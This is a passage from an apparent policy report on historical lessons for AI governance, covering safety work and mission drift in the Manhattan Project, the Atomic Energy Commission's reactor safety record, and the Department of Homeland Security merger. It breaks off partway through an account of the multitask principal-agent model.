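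A larger protest came from Chicago, where the laboratory had finished most of its part in the project. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later, Franck and colleagues proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the world's nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons. They also expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, however well the United States kept its secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

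Compton took the report to Los Alamos on June 14, according to a Stanford University chronology, and gave it to Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer. The four men formed the Interim Committee's scientific panel. Two days later they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They had reason to worry that a demonstration might fail, and the United States would have very few bombs. But all four held senior posts in the project, and they took only two days to consider an argument about the next several decades of world politics. The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on June 21. Military censors later inked out parts of the report and softened a plea not to leave the decision "to military tacticians alone".

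In July Szilard wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Seventy Chicago scientists endorsed it, according to ZNetwork's *80 Years After Trinity*. Szilard also sent it to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer opposed circulating it. The petition travelled through army channels and reached Stimson's office only on August 1, while Truman was abroad. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

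The objectors could therefore write to the government but had no power to delay anything, and the officials they wanted to restrain controlled who read their arguments.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The project's most careful safety work concerned a disaster that would have killed everyone, including the people building the bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602.

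The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air lose energy by emitting radiation. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where the physicists lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, for instance, they assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei causes a reaction.

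Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to that point, whereas the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 3 metres long and 1.5 metres wide. In such a large fireball, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and take energy from them, which would help to stop the reaction.

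The physicists still wanted more research, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They noted that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere, with catastrophic effects around the world.

This was good safety research inside a secret weapons programme. The project had several of the world's best physicists, who knew enough to find each other's mistakes and shared the danger if they missed one. But LA-602 dates from 1946, after the first bombs had exploded, so it doesn't show how complete the analysis was when Oppenheimer approved the first test. And because the early answer was reassuring, Groves never had to choose between addressing this danger and keeping to his schedule.

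### Radiation at the plants and laboratories

The project set up a health division in Chicago in 1942 and a health group at Los Alamos the next year. They adopted the pre-war limit for external radiation of 0.1 roentgen a day, which was far above modern limits but in line with expert advice at the time. Plutonium was a harder problem because nobody had handled it in quantity before. According to the notes to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, Louis Hempelmann, who led the Los Alamos health group, wrote to Oppenheimer about its hazards in August 1944. In 1945, after animal experiments, the project cut the amount of plutonium it would accept in a worker's body from five micrograms to one.

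Groves also took the danger of a large accident seriously. Gephart (2010), in *A Short History of Waste Management at the Hanford Site*, explains that Groves moved plutonium production from the eastern United States to the thinly settled Hanford area in Washington State for both safety and secrecy. Groves feared that a large release of radiation near a city would start a congressional investigation and expose the project. Here secrecy encouraged caution, because a large accident would have been impossible to hide.

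Hanford's routine releases were easier to hide. Its reactors made plutonium inside uranium fuel, which workers then dissolved in acid to extract the plutonium. This released radioactive iodine-131, which people take in through milk and other food and which collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to let the fuel stand before dissolving it. About two-thirds of the iodine remains after five days, but less than a millionth after six months.

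In its first years, Hanford waited only a few days before processing its used fuel, because the project urgently wanted plutonium. The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, a review of research on the releases, gives this short wait as the main reason about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped between 1944 and 1947. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 released fewer than 20 curies. ATSDR's *About Exposure to I-131*, from the US agency that studies toxic substances, gives 1945 as the worst year. Scientists did not yet understand the danger from contaminated milk well, but they knew that the fuel was highly radioactive and would become less so with time. Hanford later extended the wait to about six months. The government did not tell nearby residents the scale of the releases until 1986.

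Hanford began extracting plutonium on December 26, 1944, two days after Rotblat sailed for Britain and weeks after Alsos had found that Germany had no bomb. The hurry that caused these releases therefore had little to do with a race with Germany.

### The Trinity test

The project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Doctors at Los Alamos prepared for fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion scatters downwind. In May the project had exploded 100 tons of ordinary explosive mixed with radioactive material, partly to study how the radioactive material would spread. James Nolan, an army doctor, worked on safety and evacuation procedures, and soldiers stood ready to move residents.

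The test date depended on politics, because Truman was to meet Joseph Stalin at Potsdam the next day and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. Thunderstorms arrived on the night of the test, and rain would have brought fallout down in concentrated patches. Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the explosion by an hour and a half but did not wait for another day.

Fallout landed on nearby communities and contaminated laundry and the rainwater people collected from their roofs, as Makhijani describes. The army did not evacuate them and said publicly that an ammunition store had exploded. Because residents had no warning, they could not take even simple precautions, such as staying indoors or covering their water.

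Stafford Warren, the project's medical director, recommended after the test that nobody hold another of similar size within 150 miles of inhabited land. For its 1946 tests, the United States chose Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, 110 miles from Rongelap Atoll, where people had lived for centuries. Warren was willing to learn from a near miss, but he could only advise. Los Alamos kept studying the question, and Reines's *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* reviewed how fallout spreads to judge whether further tests would endanger American lives and property.

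### The Daghlian and Slotin accidents

Two Los Alamos physicists died after postwar accidents in experiments with the same ball of plutonium. Each was surrounding the ball with material that reflected neutrons back into it, to find out how close it was to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly. The assembly went critical, and he died 25 days later.

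On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment, holding the two halves of a metal shell apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin pulled it open, probably saving the others in the room, but died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

The wartime schedule cannot directly explain either death, because Japan had announced its surrender six days before the first accident. A likelier cause is habit. The laboratory had grown used to dangerous methods when every week seemed to matter, and it kept using them for nine months after the first physicist died. It changed them only after a second physicist died, this time from an accident in front of witnesses.

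### The plutonium injections

The project's worst medical research began with a legitimate safety question. Doctors could measure plutonium in a worker's urine but did not know how much remained in the body. Animals excreted plutonium at different rates, so results from animal studies did not reliably apply to people. By 1944 the medical team under Warren had decided on a controlled human experiment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

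Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors at four hospitals injected 30 people with radioactive elements, 18 of them with plutonium, according to the museum's *Health and Environment*. The first to receive plutonium was Ebb Cade, a Black construction worker hospitalized in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after a car accident. The doctors did not ask for his consent. The injections had no medical benefit for the patients, and some of the doctors did not know exactly what they were injecting.

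The experiments were productive safety research in the narrow sense that their results helped protect workers, by letting doctors estimate how much plutonium a person had absorbed. But the doctors protected workers by using patients as test material. Secrecy made this much easier, since a patient who did not know that plutonium existed could hardly refuse it. The secrecy continued after the war. In April 1947 an official of the new civilian atomic agency ordered staff to keep secret any human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

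Across the programme, safety work was best when a mistake would have killed the scientists or revealed the project, and much worse when the danger fell on outsiders who did not know about it. The deaths of Slotin and Daghlian are partial exceptions, because the two men knowingly took most of the risk themselves.

### Whether the project drifted

The Manhattan Project is a weaker example of mission drift than it first appears. Its scientists thought they were building a deterrent against Germany, but its leaders had wanted a usable weapon from early on. In March 1942, before the army took over, Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush told him that successful use of atomic bombs might decide the war, and that it would be very serious if the enemy got them first. Only the second purpose, getting the bomb before the enemy did, disappeared in 1944. Throughout, the organisation worked to build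 a bomb as quickly as it could.

Some evidence suggests that the leaders' purpose changed too. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Officials still discussed the bomb as a deterrent that year, but by the end of 1944 they were preparing to use it against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one. They made this change gradually and in secret, without asking the scientists whether they would still take part. The change was smaller than it seemed to people such as Rotblat, who had known only part of the original purpose.

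The project also differs from the worrying case in AI, where an organisation founded for safety research turns to developing AI capabilities. It was always a weapons programme, with safety work attached, so it cannot show how such a shift happens.

The Manhattan Project's history counts against a simple account in which rivalry causes all the haste. In the basic race model, a leader with a large enough lead can take every safety precaution and still win. By December 1944 the American lead over Germany was about as large as a lead can be, yet the project still processed fuel too early at Hanford and tested a bomb on a stormy night to suit a diplomatic timetable. The war with Japan, distrust of the Soviet Union and fear of Congress had replaced the German bomb as reasons to hurry. A government that justifies an AI programme by pointing to one rival could likewise find new reasons to hurry if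 that rival fell behind.

In January 1947 the army handed the programme to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Former project researchers had already proposed continuing the wartime radiation studies on people, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The Atomic Energy Commission and Postwar Biomedical Radiation Research*. Most of the new agency's budget would go to secret weapons work.

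## The US Atomic Energy Commission and reactor safety, 1946 to 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme from 1947 until January 1975. For the last twenty of those years, it had a dual legal mandate to promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Its history is closer to AI development than the Manhattan Project's is, because private companies built and sold the reactors. The AEC also left full records of who paid for safety research and who kept the results from the public.

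### The dual mandate and the "nuclear power race"

In 1946 Congress gave the AEC a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and told it to put weapons first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that forecasts at the time showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Officials were more afraid of losing prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, described a "nuclear power race" in 1953 and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would move towards it.

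The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards. Power companies were slow to invest, because reactors cost more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the AEC build six reactors itself, and their supporters argued that the United States was falling behind its rivals. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, but the AEC now badly needed to show that private companies were building reactors. Commissioner Willard Libby had already worried that regulation might end the industry before it was established. Mazuzan and Walker, in *Controlling the Atom*, describe the AEC as persistently trying to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold the industry back.

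The two duties soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and engineers had little experience with the design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, concluded that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC had not yet approved the project when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved it by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before they ran the reactor. The AEC refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

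Congress responded in 1957 by making the AEC publish the panel's reports on reactor applications and hold a public hearing on each application. The companies finished the reactor, and in 1966 loose pieces of metal blocked the flow of coolant and damaged two fuel assemblies. The pieces were not on the construction drawings, so even a careful reviewer of the plans would have missed them.

Congress had openly asked the AEC to promote nuclear power, so the agency's eagerness to do so was not mission drift. But that eagerness does support the claim that states reward visible results, because members of Congress could count reactors and had no similar way to measure safety. Walker and Wellock conclude that officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

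### The 1957 accident study and its unpublished update

Companies would not run large reactors without insurance against a catastrophe. In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would add $500 million of cover to the $60 million that private insurers offered. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which worked under contract to the AEC, answered in a report, WASH-740. The worst accident it considered would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the insurance available. The estimates drew little reaction, and Congress passed the Act with little debate.

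The Act covered only reactors that the AEC licensed within ten years of its passage. At a 1964 hearing about the deadline, Holifield casually asked whether the AEC would update the study, and a commissioner said yes. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) uses the AEC's internal papers to describe what happened next.

| | WASH-740, 1957 | Update, 1964 to 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor's electrical output | 100 to 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
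| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | 45,000, in one early estimate |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe at each reactor | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, as an educated guess | At most 1 in 500, from operating experience |

Some AEC officials had hoped that seven years of progress would make the estimates less alarming. But the Brookhaven team's task was to describe the worst accident that nobody could rule out, so it assumed that the safety equipment would fail and the containment building would have a large hole. Since reactors had also grown much larger, the results were worse than before. The team soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries, partly because the figures were so uncertain and partly because they would cause an outcry.

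The AEC then hired a company to estimate how unlikely such an accident was. The company had only 1,500 reactor-years of experience to draw on (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If each reactor's yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 500, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without one would be 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5 per cent, so the company could be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was no higher than 1 in 500. It believed the real risk was much lower, but the record was too short to prove it. Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge of the update, cited expert judgements as low as one in a billion.

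These results put the AEC in a difficult position. Opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal industry, would use the worst case against it. If the AEC instead assumed that the safety equipment worked, the estimated damage would be so small that Congress might ask why reactors needed government insurance at all. John Palfrey, a commissioner, told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear.

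Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, whose chairman suggested sending Congress only a short letter. The AEC did so in June 1965, after its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, cleared a draft with Holifield. The two-page letter gave no figures. It said that accidents had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate. A commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated", which was technically true because the AEC had never finished it.

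The AEC paid for the study, chose who saw it and decided not to publish it. Walker thinks scientists lost little, because the update contained no major discovery and the letter summarised its conclusions accurately. But the AEC had consulted the industry while misleading the public, and he concludes that its commitment to nuclear development compromised its work as a regulator. Walker was the official historian of the AEC's successor, which had some reason to welcome criticism of the old agency, but he had full access to the documents and defends the AEC on many other points.

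### Emergency cooling and the breeder reactor

A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, because radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying. This heat starts at about 7 per cent of the normal level, which is enough to melt the fuel if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Until the mid-1960s engineers relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactive material. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that nobody could be certain that the building would survive a meltdown. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which would flood the fuel with water after a break. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its findings.

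Engineers had never tested emergency cooling in a working reactor. The AEC planned to do so in Idaho with the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in which researchers would deliberately cause an accident. The AEC had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it expected the main experiments to start in late 1974, years after companies had begun running the large reactors that the tests were supposed to check.

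Milton Shaw, who led the AEC's reactor development division, controlled this research. His main job was to develop new reactors, above all the breeder, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee saw as a nearly endless source of energy. The AEC's separate regulatory staff reviewed licence applications, but they had to ask Shaw's division for the experiments they needed and sometimes could not find out what those would cost or when they would finish. Outside advisers complained about this arrangement in 1965. The AEC set up a committee to decide which research mattered most, but it met fourteen times that autumn without reaching a decision.

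In the late 1960s the Vietnam War and new social programmes strained the federal budget. Budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it already considered reactors safe enough to license. Shaw had limited money and gave a growing share of it to breeder safety. Annual spending on the safety of light-water reactors, the type that companies were building, fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

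This is the closest the AEC came to mission drift. Safety research on existing reactors shrank while companies ordered more and larger ones, and nobody announced that it had become less important. Competition with the Soviet Union had helped create the hurry in 1954, but officials now defended the breeder mainly as a way to meet the demand for energy. Money was only one cause of the delay to LOFT. The contractor also managed the project badly, the AEC redesigned the reactor in 1967 to study emergency cooling, and Shaw insisted on strict quality standards for its parts. The contractor objected that such standards made little sense for a reactor that researchers meant to damage, but Shaw feared that a faulty part would spoil the results.

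### The failed tests of 1970 and 1971

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model reactor core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where commercial reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But the result surprised the researchers, so they could not fully trust their methods for predicting how real systems would behave.

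Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found a related problem in the metal tubes that hold the fuel. If the tubes become brittle and shatter, the core can collapse into a mass that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950.

Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulatory staff's review of the problem, learned that budget cuts would eliminate the jobs of eight of the twelve researchers on the Idaho support work. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Workers had already taken the test model apart to build a better one, and there was no money to put it back together.

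The AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the Joint Committee. Two committee members heard about them on a visit to Idaho, and the *Washington Post* reported the story on May 26, 1971. Seaborg then asked the White House budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million. Another senior official thought the AEC needed at least $30 million.

On June 19 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,300 degrees. Hanauer's group had not finished its review, and some of its members doubted the computer programs behind the rules. But the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder. Walker concludes that the AEC acted quickly mainly for political reasons. The rules had some technical merit, since they assumed a very severe accident and forced some reactors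 to run at lower power. However, Oak Ridge scientists privately told the AEC that the 2,300-degree limit might be too high.

These doubts became public at national hearings on the rules, which opened in January 1972 and continued into 1973. Lawyers and scientists for the critics could question the AEC's experts directly. Researchers from Oak Ridge, including Philip Rittenhouse, testified that they did not think the interim rules were cautious enough, and the hearings revealed that some of the AEC's regulatory staff had objected before the rules came out. The hearings improved the rules largely by exposing what the AEC's own experts already thought. In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees and added a limit on how much of the metal could oxidise.

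### How the AEC treated its critics

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the AEC funded. In October 1969 they argued that if every American received the radiation dose that federal guidelines allowed for the population, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They called for a limit at least ten times lower. Most radiation experts rejected their assumptions. The limits applied at the edge of a nuclear plant, so the whole population could not receive anything close to that dose. One commissioner estimated that all existing and planned plants would cause less than one extra case a year.

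Seaborg opposed silencing the two men, and the commissioners agreed that other scientists should answer them. But a Livermore manager made Tamplin revise a paper that discussed reactor safety and called for a halt to reactor construction. In 1970 Tamplin lost eleven of his twelve staff. The laboratory blamed budget cuts and said that most of those who moved had agreed to do so. Walker finds this unconvincing, because other groups lost far less and the AEC had found no fault with Tamplin's work until he criticised the agency. Both men kept speaking in public, which Joseph Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos. They lost support among scientists because they attacked their opponents so harshly.

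Gofman and Tamplin's campaign probably made the rules stricter. The AEC's regulatory staff had independently proposed lower radiation limits, but the Joint Committee blocked them early in 1970. By June 1971, public confidence was falling, and the AEC feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first and take over some of its authority. That month the AEC overrode the committee's objections and proposed that reactor designers aim for a dose of 5 millirem a year at the plant boundary, a hundredth of the legal limit for an individual. Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for a tenth of that limit.

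Alvin Weinberg, a very different critic, directed Oak Ridge and had promoted nuclear power since 1945, when he told senators that it could "cure as well as kill". He also supported his researchers' work on reactor safety. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalled Holifield telling him in 1972 that it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. He lost his post the next year. This is Weinberg's own account, and he had also quarrelled with the AEC over which type of reactor to develop. If he lost his post because of his concern about safety, the pressure reached even a laboratory director who wanted nuclear power to succeed.

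### The case for the AEC

The AEC paid for most of the public research that found these problems. Its safety research budget rose from about $24 million in 1963 to $35 million in 1966, and in 1967 the AEC had more than fifty safety projects under way. Scientists at its own laboratories made the alarming accident estimates, ran the cooling tests that failed, and reported the results on brittle fuel tubes.

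The manufacturers did their own safety work but resisted paying for more. In 1968 their representatives told the AEC that existing designs were safe enough without major new research, and one predicted that companies would build reactors in populated areas before further results came in. The AEC's regulatory staff refused to allow reactors in the middle of cities until they had better evidence. They had also opposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, because of the earthquake danger. When the outside safety panel warned in 1965 that the steel vessel around a reactor core might burst, manufacturers said this could not happen. The regulatory staff nevertheless issued stricter guidelines, and by 1968 the panel was satisfied that designs and inspections had improved substantially.

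The AEC probably did better on reactor safety than the industry would have done alone. Its scientists were good at finding faults, and its regulators sometimes acted on them. But when a finding threatened the growth of nuclear power, the same few officials could withhold the results or delay the next experiment.

### The 1974 split

Congress's advisers had considered a separate safety agency as early as 1956 but thought there were too few experts to staff two bodies. In 1961 the AEC put its regulators under their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different site. These changes gave the regulators some independence but left the research budget with Shaw's division. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw's division into its own, and Shaw resigned.

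The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on October 11, 1974, split the AEC in two (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated civilian nuclear power, and development went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress acted partly out of concern for safety, but after the 1973 oil crisis it also wanted to bring scattered energy research programmes together.

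After the split, the NRC had its own reactor safety research division, so the people who licensed reactors no longer had to ask a development office for experiments. Public catalogues such as The Online Books Page's *More about U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Division of Reactor Safety Research* list its contractors' reports. In December 1978 LOFT finally tested emergency cooling with a nuclear core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the researchers had predicted. The tests that caused alarm in 1970 had exaggerated the danger, and the AEC could have learned this years earlier if it had treated the work as urgent.

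It is harder to show that the split improved the research. Before the Act, the AEC had already designed LOFT and built much of it, and both Ray's reform and the hearings had taken place. The NRC (2014) credits the separation with ensuring "credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but it was judging its own record. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and its operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC, where many of the staff had come from the AEC. According to the Innovation Reform Project (2026), the NRC had no comprehensive system for inspecting reactors based on risk until 2000.

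The Act also created a separate regulator only for civilian nuclear power. The government's weapons plants, including Hanford, went to the development agency and then to the Department of Energy, which ran them and judged whether they were safe. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review their safety, but the board could only make recommendations.

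## The creation of the US Department of Homeland Security

In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly to protect its safety work. In 2002, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, it merged 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Many already had duties besides preventing terrorism. The Coast Guard rescued sailors and inspected ships, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helped after floods and hurricanes. What happened to those duties matters for AI because the US government has since moved its AI testing closer to its security agencies.

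President George W. Bush first opposed a new department, then proposed one larger than any existing plan. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a fight in Congress, but mainly to advance domestic aims unrelated to security. By giving agencies security duties without extra money, he could make them take resources from their older work, which would then shrink without anyone voting to cut it. Cohen and colleagues think earlier presidents also used reorganisations to gain control, including Jimmy Carter when he created the Department of Energy.

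Records of hours and budgets can help us judge whether the agencies did less of their older work and whether they did it less well, but not what Bush intended.

### Coast Guard hours and results

The best records come from the Coast Guard, which logs the hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission. *Coast Guard Programs* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the average yearly hours before the attacks with the hours in the fiscal year ending in September 2003.

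| Mission | Hours before the attacks | Hours in 2003 | Change | Measured result, 2001 and 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | 19,291 | 254,640 | +1,220% | No measure yet |
| Stopping illegal migration | 29,642 | 53,559 | +81% | 82.5% and 85.3% of migrants stopped or deterred |
| Icebreaking | 11,935 | 17,217 | +44% | 7 days of closed waterways in both years |
| Buoys and other navigation aids | 112,148 | 110,456 | −2% | 1,677 and 1,523 collisions and groundings |
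| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | −22% | 84.2% and 87.7% of lives in danger saved |
| Policing US fishing boats | 91,255 | 67,576 | −26% | 98.6% and 97.1% of fishermen obeying the rules |
| Stopping drug smuggling | 122,694 | 69,268 | −44% | 2003 figure not yet available |

Total hours rose by 39 per cent, and all of the increase went to security missions. But work against drug smuggling lost more hours than any other mission, even though the 2002 law that created the department classed it as homeland security.

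GAO could compare hours and results for seven missions, including two that the table leaves out. Results were stable for four missions and improved for three, although hours had fallen for four of the seven. Coast Guard officials pointed out that they had received fewer distress calls, and that boats on security patrol were sometimes already close to people who needed rescuing. Local police and fire departments had also taken over some rescues, and new lights on buoys needed fewer service visits.

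Some of the good results may not be real. The Coast Guard detected 153 illegal entries by foreign fishing boats in 2003, down from 219 in 2001, and counted this as an improvement. But it had also cut its hours on this work by 16 per cent, and crews who patrol less see fewer intruders. The rescue figures are harder to dismiss, because they count lives saved. However, the Coast Guard had no data on how many rescues local services had taken over, so it could not tell how much of the success was its own.

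### Ship inspections and pollution

The hours also exclude most of the Coast Guard's work on preventing accidents. Its staff inspect ships and respond to oil spills largely without using boats or aircraft, so GAO could not measure how much effort had moved away from marine safety and environmental protection. These two missions together took 11 per cent of the operating budget. Officials acknowledged that some effort had moved to port security. They had also issued guidance that let local units skip lower-priority boardings, inspect some vessels less often and leave small spills to state and local agencies where possible. Such guidance attracts much less attention than a change in the law, so prevention work could shrink with little public debate.

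GAO had seen no harm from these changes by early 2004, and later figures were mostly reassuring. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of Mission Performance* (2008) shows that the five-year average of deaths and injuries at sea fell from 1,651 in 2001 to 1,277 in 2005. Spills, adjusted for the amount of oil and chemicals shipped, fell by more than half between 2001 and 2006. But five-year averages change slowly, so the effects of a decline in inspections could take years to appear.

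The average for deaths and injuries rose to 1,400 in 2006, partly because the Coast Guard had begun to include recreational boating. It had also set its 2006 target assuming that new inspection rules for towing vessels would be in force, but it had not issued them. The delay fits Cuéllar's warning in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that new missions and budget changes were constraining the Coast Guard's work as a regulator. The delay is weak evidence by itself, since government agencies often issue rules late.

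### Whether the merger caused the change

The attacks probably caused most of the early change, because the change began before the merger. In November 2002, months before the Coast Guard joined the department, GAO reported that security work was already affecting law enforcement and marine safety. Hours spent policing US fishing boats were lowest in fiscal year 2002, almost 38 per cent below their old level, and started to recover the next year.

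The budget of the Coast Guard, the largest agency with substantial non-security work, also grew by 32 per cent in real terms between 2001 and 2003. This counts against the claim by Cohen and colleagues that agencies received new duties without more money, at least in the Coast Guard's case. However, its budget later declined in real terms while the department's grew, according to Chuck Hill's CG Blog (2015).

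A bipartisan group of legislators had tried to protect the Coast Guard's safety and environmental work by keeping the agency out of the department. They failed, but section 888 of the 2002 law forbids the secretary of homeland security from substantially reducing any Coast Guard mission. It also requires the department's inspector general to review all the missions every year, with particular attention to the non-security missions.

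These reviews were less useful than they might seem. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) puts non-security hours at about 10 per cent above their level before the attacks. But the 2011 total includes about 69,000 hours of marine safety and environmental work, which the Coast Guard did not report before 2005. The remaining hours, for rescue, fisheries, navigation aids and icebreaking, fell 13 per cent, from 298,027 before the attacks to 259,116 in 2011.

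By 2008, the hours spent on these four missions had recovered to within 4 per cent of their old level. They then fell along with the Coast Guard's total hours, a drop that officials blamed partly on ageing ships and aircraft. Port security lost hours too, so the decline looks more like a shortage of working equipment than a continuing shift towards security. The inspector general did not check whether the hours were accurate or whether the Coast Guard had assigned them to the right missions.

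### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

FEMA's history gives the merger's critics a stronger case. President Carter had formed FEMA by combining several agencies, and Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, notes that its interest in terrorism had been limited to domestic political radicals. After FEMA joined the department in March 2003, its director no longer reported directly to the president. A separate office focused on terrorism ran most of the grants that helped states and cities prepare for emergencies.

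In July 2004 FEMA held an exercise that simulated a hurricane flooding New Orleans. The follow-up planning ran short of money, and officials had not finished it when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. More than a thousand people died in the storm and its aftermath, and FEMA was slow to deliver food, water and buses.

The security purpose may not have been the main cause. FEMA also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and coped better with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, when it was already in the department. The merger also lengthened FEMA's chain of command. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes additional layers of bureaucracy with overlapping oversight of the agency. Such layers could slow a disaster response whatever the department's purpose.

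The Coast Guard was also part of the Department of Homeland Security, and it rescued more than 33,000 people after Hurricane Katrina. Unlike FEMA, it had kept its own crews, helicopters and commanders, and the law protected its missions. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA similar protection and returned much of its preparedness work.

### The multitask model

Economists have a general explanation for why an organisation might neglect part of its work even if nobody wants it to. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who gives a worker several tasks. The employer cannot see the worker's effort directly and has to judge it from results, which are easy to measure for some tasks and hard or impossible for others. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable tasks, the worker tries harder at them and spends less time on the rest. Teachers who earn bonuses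 for test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

In the simplest case, the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

bonus = value of the measured work − (value of the other work × amount of it displaced)

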